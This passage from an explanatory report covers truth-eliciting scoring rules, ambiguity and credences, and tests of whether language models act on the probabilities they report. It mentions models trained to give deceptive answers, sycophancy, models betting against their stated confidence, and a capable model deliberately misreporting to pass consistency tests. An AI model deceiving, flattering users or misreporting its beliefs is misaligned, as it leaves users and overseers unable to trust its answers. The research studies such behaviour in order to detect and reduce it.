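To do this, the organiser has to know the common prior, which the Bayesian Truth Serum does not require. In the road example, the organiser would treat "fair" as a forecast that a randomly chosen resident has a 1/3 chance of also saying "fair", and "unfair" as a forecast that the chance is 2/7. If others are honest, the café owner believes the chance is 1/3, so an honest answer gives her the forecast she would choose. Under the quadratic rule, lying increases her expected penalty by (1/3 − 2/7)², or about 0.002. At $100 per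 point, she would lose only 23 cents on average. Miller and colleagues note that the organiser can scale up the payments to make effort worthwhile.

A more serious problem, which larger payments don't solve, is that residents can earn more by coordinating their answers than by being honest. Suppose they all agree to say "unfair" whatever they think. Each then has a penalty of (2/7)², or about 0.08, compared with an expected penalty of at least 0.20 if everyone were honest. Nobody gains by breaking the agreement, because saying "fair" would raise their penalty to 0.11. The agreement is therefore also an equilibrium, even though the answers contain no information about what anyone thinks. Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms* suggests that one participant known to be scrupulously honest may be enough to make everyone expect honesty, but this seems optimistic when people can earn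 more by agreeing to lie.

The Bayesian Truth Serum does not reward such an agreement. If everyone says "unfair" and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are equal and everyone earns zero. But residents could all say the opposite of what they think, predict accordingly, and earn no less than if they were honest.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes paying people according to mutual information, a measure of how much we can learn about one person's answer from another's. Mutual information is zero if everyone always gives the same answer or answers at random. It can't rise when people distort what they know, so a group can't gain by distorting its answers. But it stays the same if everyone swaps "fair" and "unfair", because the swapped answers are just as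 informative to anyone who knows about the swap.

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) aims for a stronger property, that honesty is rewarded whatever strategy other people use. Its method for yes-or-no questions treats other people's reports as a noisy measurement of the truth and corrects for the noise. This suits a class marking one another's homework, where each solution is right or wrong even if the teacher hasn't checked it. It is harder to apply to the fairness of a road, because if there is no fact about fairness, the residents' answers have nothing to measure.

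### Do the payments change people's answers?

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum on a question that let them detect false answers. Participants said whether they recognised names, brands and scientific terms, a third of which didn't exist. Some participants also received a bonus for every item they claimed to recognise, 10 cents in the first experiment and 25 cents in the second.

| Incentive | Invented items "recognised", first experiment | Invented items "recognised", second experiment |
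|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 24% |
| Bonus for recognising items | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and bonus | 14% | 16% |

People paid under the truth serum claimed to recognise nearly as many real items as people with neither incentive, so they hadn't simply become reluctant to say "yes".

The first experiment doesn't show that the formula caused the improvement. Participants were told that the scoring rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it, and that alone might have made them more honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, calls this "the intimidation method". The second experiment is more convincing because participants saw what each answer paid. Those who also had the bonus claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, apparently because they learned that exaggeration didn't pay. In a third experiment,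 27 people received the payments with no explanation and no request to be honest. They also claimed fewer invented items towards the end, but their overall rate was 19%, not much lower than the 24% among people with neither incentive in the second experiment.

Researchers have also tested the truth serum by asking people online to flip coins or roll dice and report the results. The review objects that respondents had no reason to flip the coin. Theory doesn't predict an effect here either, because a person who gets heads learns nothing about how many others did. An honest report therefore has no advantage over a false one. If people became more honest, it was probably because of what they read in the instructions.

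The results for ordinary survey questions are mixed. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022), in *Incentives in surveys*, used the truth serum in a large survey about health and happiness. The payments made no difference when people started with a blank form. When an answer was already selected, people tended to leave it. The payments reduced this bias on well-being questions by getting people to put in more effort, but had no effect on health questions. A preregistered attempt to replicate an earlier positive result with rating scales also found no significant difference between people paid under the truth serum and people paid just for taking part.

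Surveys about how much people would pay for something are known to be biased because people tend to answer differently when the money is hypothetical. Weaver and Prelec found that the truth serum eliminated this bias in a question about contributing to a public good. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes another study in which it eliminated the bias for only one of the goods tested. The payments seem to help most when people have a clear reason to exaggerate or are being careless. They would improve little if most people were already answering honestly.

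### Peer prediction for language models

Developers face a similar problem when a language model answers questions that nobody can easily check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to this case. Several models answer the same question, and a separate "expert" model tries to predict one model's answer, first without help and then after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert reads earns

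log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

An informative answer should make the other answers easier to predict, even when those answers are wrong, just as someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes other people will make.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which restored most of its lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet this worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who hears from an informant. A weak juror has to rely on the informant, while a clever one can work out the answer alone, so a misleading informant does more damage to the weak juror's predictions and gets a much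 lower score.

The method is vulnerable when many models deceive in the same way. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored better when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored better when two or three were. The method held up better with a smaller expert. It also worked unevenly across subjects, with a correlation between a model's score and its accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Even the humanities questions had answer keys, so this experiment can't show how well the method would work on a question without one, such as the fairness of the road.

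The crowd can also be copies of a single model, which come closer to sharing a prior than any group of people could. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used this approach to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear. For each true-or-false question, a small model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how often people would say "true". The truth-serum formula scored the responses against one another, and training made high-scoring ones more likely.

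Before training, the model changed its answer on 23% of test questions when the user stated an opinion. After training, it did so on 4%, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Three of the four other models that Mytsyk and colleagues tried showed no clear improvement on these questions, though one of the three showed little sycophancy before training.

The truth serum may not have worked for the reason the theory gives. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full formula, although that part of the score doesn't depend on the model's answer. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this. They also found that Robust BTS, a version with stronger theoretical guarantees for small groups, didn't reduce sycophancy, while a simpler scheme with weaker guarantees did. The simpler scheme asks for no predictions and rewards a response for matching another,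 with a larger reward when the shared answer has been rare. They suspect that the larger reward for rare answers is responsible for the reduction, but they ran each version only once.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a panel of models as judges. Each judge is rewarded based on how its judgments compare with the others', and the model that writes the answers learns to satisfy the majority. Mistakes the judges share are therefore a particular concern, because training encourages the answering model to learn them too.

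### Honest opinions and correct ones

Economists often call an answer "truthful" when it matches what the person believes. In this report, such an answer is "honest", and it can still be false. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, 54% of people paid under the truth serum claimed to recognise "interjunction", an invented grammar term. They had probably confused it with "interjection" and answered honestly. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their training method would likewise preserve any errors a model sincerely held.

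In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed a rule that treats a surprisingly common answer as a sign of the truth, picking whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. It works when a well-informed minority knows the right answer and expects the majority to get it wrong. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on five language models, with 25 responses from each. On a set of very hard yes-or-no questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. On the paper's other sets of questions, the opposite answer did no better than chance.

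The models tended to make the same mistakes, so extra responses increased agreement without adding much evidence. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, no choice was correct, but the choices of some pairs of models still had correlations as high as 0.35. A scheme that rewards models for helping to predict one another's answers could therefore reward a shared quirk as readily as shared knowledge.

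Human crowds can share mistakes too, and on a question of values there may be no known answer to check them against. If the editor's survey worked perfectly and 60% of residents honestly called the plan fair, the father could accept that figure and still argue that those residents were wrong, perhaps because most of them live on the other side of town.

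## When does a single probability misdescribe what a person thinks?

The scoring rules and choice lists described so far assume that the respondent has one number to report. But she may have only a rough range in mind, or no opinion until somebody asks.

### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised a choice that separates people with one number from people without. Suppose Nora will draw a ball from an urn that holds 90. Thirty are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, and she has no idea how many there are of each. She makes two choices between bets, each of which pays $100 if she wins:

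- a bet on red, or a bet on black;
- a bet on "red or yellow", or a bet on "black or yellow".

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. Let r, b and y be Nora's credences in the three colours. If she bets on whatever she thinks more likely, her first choice implies r > b. Her second implies b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r, so no values of r, b and y fit both choices.

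Every bet has the same prize, so a dislike of risk can't explain the pattern. State-dependent utility can't explain it either. If $100 were worth more to her after a red ball, we would multiply r by some factor, but the same factor would appear in both inequalities and they would still conflict.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately, although the behaviour is deliberate and follows a simple rule. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle because the two pairs differ only in what happens if the ball is yellow. Savage chose this way when Ellsberg tested him, and kept to his choices after seeing that they conflicted with his theory.

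Howard Raiffa used a coin to argue against these preferences. Under plan A, Nora bets on red if the coin lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. Under plan B, she bets on black for heads and on "red or yellow" for tails. Plan A gives her the bet she prefers whichever way the coin lands, so she should prefer plan A. But whatever ball she draws, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give her a 50% chance. Ellsberg replied that the coin changes the problem. He had a point, because the coin makes the unknown mix of black and yellow irrelevant, while the mix matters to someone who has to bet on black without the coin.

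### Sets of probabilities

Perhaps Nora's state of mind is better described by the set of all probability assignments that her information allows. Red's probability is 1/3 in all of them, but black's ranges from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning | Chance if black and yellow are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
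| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Someone who picks the bet with the best worst case will choose red and then "black or yellow", as most people did. Ellsberg's rule is less pessimistic. It takes a weighted average of a bet's chance of winning in the worst case and under the person's best estimate, with more weight on the estimate the more she trusts it. If Nora gives her estimate a weight of 3/4, she makes the same choices. Black is worth 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.25 to her, compared with 0.33 for red, and "red or yellow" is worth 0.58, compared with 0.67 for "black or yellow".

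A choice list would misrepresent her beliefs. She would swap a bet on black for a lottery ticket with a 25% chance of winning, and do the same for yellow, so her "credences" in the two colours would add up to 50%, even though she knows that 67% of the balls are black or yellow. An observer who asked about only one colour would not see this discrepancy.

Estimates of what people want go wrong in the same way. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of an illness somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3 and can't decide whether to treat it. An observer who records the midpoint, 0.2, will conclude that she considers a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm. But if she is comparing worst cases, she considers it only three times as bad, because she is weighing 0.9 expected false alarms (treating when the chance is 0.1) against 0.3 expected missed illnesses (not treating when the chance is 0.3) and finds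 them equally bad.

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions, like the colours in the urn. On average, people were only mildly averse to the unknown odds. Their choices fitted expected utility about as well as choices in a similar experiment where people knew all the probabilities.

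That average hides a split among participants. A model that treats the three states as equally likely better described 44.8% of them, while a model that weights the good and bad unknown payoffs differently better described another 42.9%. Assuming a single probability is therefore reasonable for many people and wrong for many others, and finding out which group a person belongs to takes a good number of choices from that person.

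Ellsberg's pattern also depends on how beliefs are measured. Go and Anderson (2026), in *What I Disbelieve*, asked people to rank how strongly they disbelieved various claims, with 0 for no disbelief and higher numbers for more. The pattern was much weaker in these rankings than in bets, which suggests that part of it comes from how people bet rather than what they believe. Rankings can also distinguish two states of mind that "50%" does not separate. A person with no view can give 0 to both a claim and its opposite.

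But participants made a different mistake with rankings. They gave "A or B" roughly the average of their ranks for A and for B. Someone who ranked A at 2 and B at 6 would rank "A or B" at about 4, and so disbelieve it more than A alone, even though "A or B" is true whenever A is.

### Belief and plausibility

Another approach keeps the evidence for a claim apart from the evidence against it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains it with a die. You have seen three of its six sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three different questions about the next roll have three different answers:

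- *How confident can you be that it will be a star?* Only one side certainly has a star, so the answer is 1/6. The theory calls this Belief.
- *How plausible is a star?* Only two sides certainly don't have one, so the answer is 4/6. This is Plausibility.
- *How probable is a star?* One in three of the visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due to ignorance and would vanish if you saw every side. The 1/3 depends on assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who thought each hidden side had a 50% chance of having a star would estimate 2.5/6, or about 0.42, from the same evidence.

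Lohn's interest is in estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In one study, a group of concerned experts put it at 25% and a group of sceptics at 0.1%. Lohn shows that two such groups could, at least in principle, have exactly the same Belief in catastrophe:

| | Certainty of catastrophe (Belief) | Certainty of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
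|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

The probability here is the first column divided by the sum of the first two. In this invented example, the groups agree on the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know. The real groups probably also differed over the case for catastrophe, since the concerned experts cited the precedent of cleverer species wiping out less clever ones. Nobody can tell how much they differed, because each participant gave only one number. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

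These are good questions, but the arithmetic that follows is less reliable. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain there will be none, and an independent expert gives 20% and 80%. One standard rule for combining their judgments gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 0.042 each. Another, which counts their disagreement as ignorance, gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming, and grants that people may be worse at estimating Belief and Plausibility than probability because they have had less practice.

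### One number and its resilience

Lewis (2020) argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that people who are very unsure should still give their exact best guess, because replacing 0.37 with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" loses information. He thinks they should also say how far the guess might move, for instance that an hour's thought would probably raise or lower it by a factor of two. According to the *Credal resilience* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, a credence is more resilient the less one expects new evidence to change it.

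Suppose Nora considers every mix of black and yellow balls in the urn equally likely. Her credence is 1/3 for red and 1/3 for black. Now she watches someone draw a ball and put it back. If it is black, her credence that the next ball will be black rises to 0.45. If it is yellow, that credence falls to 0.22. Her credence in red stays at 1/3 whatever she sees. The two credences start out equal, but only the one in red is resilient. The concerned experts in the table also have a fragile credence. If their certainty of catastrophe rose by 0.001 and their ignorance fell by the same amount, their probability of catastrophe would double to 50%.

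For a questionnaire, a best guess with a resilience figure is probably better than a range. "Between 10% and 30%" doesn't show whether the respondent's best guess is 12% or 28%, and a scoring rule can reward a stated best guess. The resilience figure is harder to check because it is itself a guess about what further research would find.

Resilience doesn't justify Nora's choices, though. It matters when she can look for more evidence before deciding, but she bets once, without learning anything first. Anyone who thinks that a probability and its resilience are enough to describe what she thinks has to say that she made a mistake or that she likes known odds. If she likes known odds, the pattern in her choices comes from her preferences rather than her beliefs. An observer can't tell from her bets which description is right, and each leads to a different conclusion about what she values.

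### Overconfidence, and what asking does to it

People who do have a definite number in mind are often too sure of it. In one experiment from *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2022), American football fans guessed how many points a team would score. On average, they gave themselves a 60.5% chance of coming within five points, but they did so 37.7% of the time.

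A popular remedy is to ask for a full distribution. The respondent sees every possible result, divided into ranges, and spreads 100% probability across them. Seeing all the ranges should remind her of outcomes she had overlooked. In 2010, Haran, Moore and Morewedge found that the 90% intervals calculated from such distributions were wider than the intervals people stated directly and contained the right answer more often.

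Hu and Simmons suspected that the comparison was unfair, because it measured the two groups' confidence in different ways. They ran ten preregistered studies in which participants predicted the results of sports games or the preferences of other respondents. Some participants, chosen at random, also filled in a distribution. Then everyone answered the same questions about how confident they were in their prediction.

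Filling in a distribution usually raised people's confidence, although Hu and Simmons had expected it to lower it. In the nine studies that included a group that gave only a prediction, people who filled in a distribution put their chance of being right between 1 percentage point lower and 5 points higher than that group did. The increase was statistically significant in five studies, and no study found a significant decrease. It made little difference whether people filled in the distribution before or after making their prediction. In the study that tested accuracy, filling in a distribution did not make predictions more accurate, so the extra confidence was unwarranted. The participants were ordinary people online, and experts may react differently.

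People who assigned probabilities to the ranges became more confident, probably because most of them put over half of their probability on the three ranges nearest their own guess and could then see on the screen how right they seemed to be. People who only ticked the ranges they considered possible didn't become more confident.

An interviewer who wants to know how sure someone is should therefore ask that first and ask for the distribution afterwards.

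### Categories and words

Most of the studies that tested the older finding also supported it. Intervals calculated from distributions were wider than the ones people stated, even though filling in the distribution had made people more confident. The boxes may explain the extra width, because people apparently felt that a box ought to have something in it. In two studies, some participants first ticked the ranges they thought possible and then filled in a distribution. In the distribution, 62% of them in one study and 65% in the other gave some probability to ranges they had not ticked.

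If so, the form's designer partly decides the answer. Suppose a respondent puts 2% in each of five boxes that she considers impossible, for a total of 10%. If the designer splits each of those boxes in two and she puts 2% in each new box, the total rises to 20%, although she has learned nothing about the game.

Weak alternatives can also have the opposite effect. Hu and Simmons cite experiments by Windschitl and Chambers in which adding implausible alternatives made people consider the leading candidate more likely and bet more money on it. The effect didn't appear when people answered in numbers, so it may be a bigger problem for surveys that ask for answers in words.

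Expressing probabilities in words also causes misunderstandings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but readers tend to take it to mean 65% to 75%. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a more serious case. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, an adviser wrote that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The adviser meant 25%, but President Kennedy took the phrase to be more encouraging, and the invasion failed.

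A historian who inferred Kennedy's priorities from the adviser's 25% would get them badly wrong. Approving a plan with a 25% chance of success makes sense only if success would be at least three times as good as failure would be bad. If Kennedy had 60% in mind, success needed to be only two-thirds as good as failure was bad, which makes him look far less reckless.

### Was there a number before the question?

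A form that records only a probability doesn't show whether the person already held that credence or made it up when asked. Ines, a farmer, may report a credence she has used for months when asked for the chance of a drought next year, but she will probably make up a number on the spot when asked for the chance that her country will change its currency within 30 years.

A number that Ines makes up may still be informative. Most people have never thought about 17 × 24, yet their answers reflect something they know. If Ines works out her 20% from real knowledge of politics and banking, she should arrive at a similar figure next week, or when the question is worded differently. If she gets 20% today and 60% next week without having learned anything, she had no credence to find. A researcher can test for this by asking more than once, asking separately for the chance that the event won't happen,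 and offering a few bets. The result is a latent belief, meaning a degree of belief inferred from many answers and decisions rather than read from one report.

The bets matter most for inferring what Ines wants, because that inference needs the credence she acted on. In Hu and Simmons's football study, people's willingness to bet on their predictions had a correlation of about 0.28 with their stated confidence and almost none with the width of their stated intervals. So even a sensible-looking measure of uncertainty may have little to do with what people choose.

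A probability that Ines invents today might guide a choice she makes five minutes later, but it can't explain why she bought insurance last spring.

Small changes in the reported probability can also lead to large changes in the conclusion. Combined with her bets, Ines's report of 0.2 implied that money was worth four times as much to her in a drought. If she had said 0.1, the same bets would have implied nine times as much, and 0.3 would have implied 2.3 times. If she can honestly say only "somewhere between 10% and 30%", the observer should report the whole range from 2.3 to 9. That range supports the conclusion that she needs money more in a drought, but not a precise figure for how much more.

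## Do language models act on the probabilities they report?

A language model will give a percentage for almost any claim, but it may be making the number up, as a person might if asked about their country's currency in 30 years. To infer a model's priorities from its decisions, an observer needs the probability the model acted on, and the reported number is useful only if it is close to that probability.

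### Four ways to get a number

Researchers have several ways to find out how confident a model is. Suppose they want its confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, an example from Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024).

- *A stated number.* They ask how confident the model is, and it writes "75%".
- *Token probabilities.* A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Researchers ask "True or false?" and read off the probability of "True".
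- *Repeated answers.* They ask who directed the film 100 times. If 95 answers name Fincher, they put the model's confidence at 95%.
- *Probes.* A probe is a small separate model that reads the language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. Researchers train the probe to predict whether the sentence is true.

Each method has problems. The model picks its words partly at random, so it may write "75%" now and "85%" a minute later.

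Repeated answers also depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Suppose a model's odds of answering "yes" rather than "no" are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%, and at a temperature of 2 they drop to about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, but they know of no mechanism that would make the frequency of an answer match the model's confidence in it. The two don't match in people, since someone who was 60% sure that Fincher directed the film would probably name him all 100 times.

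Researchers who measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities have to decide which tokens to count. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 55%, "Sure" 5%, "No" 20%, "Probably" 12% and irrelevant words 8%. Its confidence is 55% if only "Yes" counts, 60% if "Sure" counts too, and 75% if researchers divide that 60% by the 80% total for "Yes", "Sure" and "No". All three figures leave out "Probably", which also expresses a view. Rewording the question can change all of the figures.

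Probes may detect something that only correlates with truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier tests of probes that were over 80% accurate on simple facts. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

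### Is there a credence behind the number?

Keeling and Street think it is plausible that models have credences, internal states that help explain what they do, but find the evidence inconclusive. Credences would explain how a model can navigate a simulated room, but statistical patterns in language might explain it too. The success of probes shows that a model's activations contain information about what is true, but a probe would also succeed if the model had desires about the claims that happened to be stronger for true ones.

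Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model trained to predict the next word could still have beliefs. They say that sceptics who deny this confuse what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and they still came to track the truth about many things. A model might likewise keep track of what is true because that helps it predict text.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling something inside a model a belief:

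- *Accuracy.* It is mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence.* It roughly obeys the rules of logic and probability, and doesn't change when a sentence is merely reworded.
- *Uniformity.* It works the same way for every subject, from geography to arithmetic.
- *Use.* The model relies on it when deciding what to output.

All four requirements come in degrees, and no single one is enough, because other properties can also satisfy it. For example, "true and easy to check online" would match "true" on almost any list of facts suitable for testing.

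Herrmann and Levinstein also doubt that the payment schemes economists use would work on models, since a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. In 2024 they thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. Models now make many more kinds of decision, so researchers can test the requirement of use by comparing what models report with what they do.

### Bets, searches and challenges

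One way to test this is to offer a model a bet. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for probabilities on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model an imaginary $100 to bet at the site's odds, told it which utility function to maximise, and stressed that it should bet in line with its beliefs.

A model that reports 70% when the odds imply 50% should bet on "yes". None of the seven models tested bet in line with its own report more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against theirs more than half the time. Six of the seven bet on the right side every time when the question was whether a fair coin would land heads, so the models weren't simply bad at betting.

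The models might have revised their probabilities when they saw the site's odds. That could explain bets that were too small, but not bets on the wrong side. A forecaster who moves from 70% towards the market's 50% might end up at 55%, but should still bet on "yes".

The models bet consistently, mostly choosing the same sides whether Pal and colleagues asked them to maximise a utility function that ignored risk or one that penalised it. Their bets may therefore have followed a stable estimate that differed from the one they reported.

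Pal and colleagues also gave models trivia questions and a search tool to use if unsure. Models generally searched more when their confidence was lower, but the relationship was only moderate, and close to zero for some models. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models were somewhat more likely to stand by answers they were confident in, but they also abandoned some confident answers and defended some doubtful ones.

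Better-calibrated models weren't reliably more consistent. The average correlation between calibration and consistency across the experiments was only 0.17, though this is a rough estimate from seven models. Repeated answers predicted behaviour better than stated numbers did, but the two methods weren't tested under the same conditions. Pal and colleagues used repeated answers only in the user-challenge experiment and only with three smaller models, and relied on stated numbers in the other two experiments.

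*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap when models could decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and declining earns nothing. A model should then answer only if it is more than 90% confident. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when the penalties were high. They would have lost much less by declining whenever their stated confidence fell below a cutoff.

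### Two tests that assume no utilities

A model that bets against the probability it reported may have misreported its credence, or it may not be pursuing the goal in its instructions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests that don't require knowing what the model is trying to achieve.

The information test checks whether a model's decisions contain information about the outcome that its reports leave out. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. In separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of the patients and rules it out in the other 60. If 20 of the 40 diagnosed patients are ill, but only 10 of the other 60 are, then the decisions contain some information about who is ill, while the reports, which are the same for every patient, contain none.

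No weighting of missed illnesses against false alarms can explain this. A model that gives more weight to missed illnesses will diagnose more of the 100 patients, and one that gives more weight to false alarms will diagnose fewer. But if its actual probability of illness is 30% for every patient, it can't pick out the ones who are ill. The same is true if the model chooses partly at random, or if it treats a 20% chance like a 30% chance, as some people do.

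The test assumes that the model's priorities are the same for every patient. Suppose a disease is more common in old people, but a model overlooks this and reports a 30% probability for everyone. If the model also gives more weight to avoiding missed diagnoses in old patients, it will diagnose more of them. Because old patients really are more likely to be ill, it will then fail the test even though its reports were sincere. Yamin and colleagues accept this limitation because behaviour alone can't distinguish such a model from one that believes old patients are at greater risk.

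A model that reported random numbers and made random decisions would pass the information test, since its decisions would contain no information for its reports to leave out. Yamin and colleagues therefore added a shift test, which checks whether a model's decisions move in a consistent direction as its reported probability rises.

With two options, "ill" and "not ill", the model should choose "ill" at least as often when it reports a higher probability. The models in the study could also defer, so the test gives each option a score. If "not ill" scores 0, "defer" 0.5 and "ill" 1, then a model that chooses "not ill" in 80% of low-risk cases and defers in the other 20% averages 0.1. Its average should rise as the reported risk rises. Yamin and colleagues don't know how a model values each option, so they search by computer for any set of scores that makes the average rise. If the search finds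 none, no utilities could explain the decisions.

A model that passes both tests behaves just like some roughly rational decision maker who believes the reported numbers. That doesn't prove the model believes them, and a sufficiently capable model could pass while deliberately misreporting.

### Sixteen failures, mostly small

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks were to diagnose heart disease, diabetes, the cause of fever in children and the cause of crying in children. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the children's cases from probability models built by a specialist. For each task, each model saw 200 cases five times each. The models gave their probability reports and decisions in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other.

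All 16 pairs of model and task failed the information test. To measure how much information the reports left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the report alone, then from the report and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error of the predictions.

| Model | Average reduction in error | Reduction for heart disease | Tasks on which it clearly passed the shift test |
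|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% | 2 of 4 |

The stronger models' reports left out little information on average, but much more about heart disease. Recalibrating the reports didn't help. If a model reports 30% for two patients but treats them differently, changing both reports to 40% doesn't restore the missing information.

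Nine of the 16 pairs clearly passed the shift test. In six more, decisions didn't always move as the reported probabilities rose, but there was no clear sign of them moving the wrong way. In the remaining pair, Llama 4 Scout's decisions about fever moved the wrong way. No model clearly passed on diabetes.

A model can fail the information test because its reports vary, even if it hides nothing. Suppose it is about 30% confident that a patient is ill but reports 25% once and 35% another time. If its decisions depend on the steadier 30%, they will contain information that a single report doesn't fully convey.

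### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, dealt with this noise by inferring a latent belief from many answers. They tested nine models in three settings, with 500 cases in each:

- deciding whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease;
- reading a transcript of the party game Werewolf and judging whether a certain player is secretly the werewolf;
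- predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result.

Each model answered 16 prompts per case: one for a numerical probability, two for a choice among five levels of likelihood, and 13 for yes-or-no decisions.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's latent belief, and that the chance of a "yes" rises with it:

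log odds of "yes" = α + β × log odds of z.

Here α and β describe how the model responds to a particular prompt. For example, with α = 2.77 and β = 2, a model with a latent belief of 0.2 answers "yes" half the time. At 0.3 it answers "yes" about 75% of the time, and at 0.1 about 16%. A larger β makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper.

Smolin and Wilder estimated these numbers from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions would fail if the answers had nothing in common.

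The method predicted the most capable models' decisions well. Given two cases with different answers, the predictions put them in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Adding a second latent number didn't improve the predictions, so there was no sign that the models' decisions also depended on, say, a separate level of caution for each case. For the strongest models, the method also predicted decisions in a setting that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to estimate α and β.

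They also tried inferring the latent belief from the single stated probability. In the best models, this kept over 90% of the full set of answers' predictive power above chance. For example, if the full set ranked 90% of pairs correctly, where chance is 50%, the stated probability alone would rank over 86% correctly.

This result is compatible with the failures that Yamin and colleagues found, because a reported probability can predict most of a model's decisions and still omit some information about who is ill. Smolin and Wilder checked for such information and found that there was usually little of it in capable models.

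Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. By that standard, the strongest models have beliefs about kidney disease and werewolves. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A hospital's risk calculator would also do well by this standard, because a single score determines everything it recommends.

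### The same choice in different words

Twelve of the 13 decision prompts came in groups of three that should all lead to the same choice. One group told the model to say "yes" in one of these situations:

- the probability of the event is above 20%;
- "yes" is a bet that wins 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't, and the bet is worth taking;
- missing the event is four times as bad as a false alarm, and "yes" has the lower expected cost.

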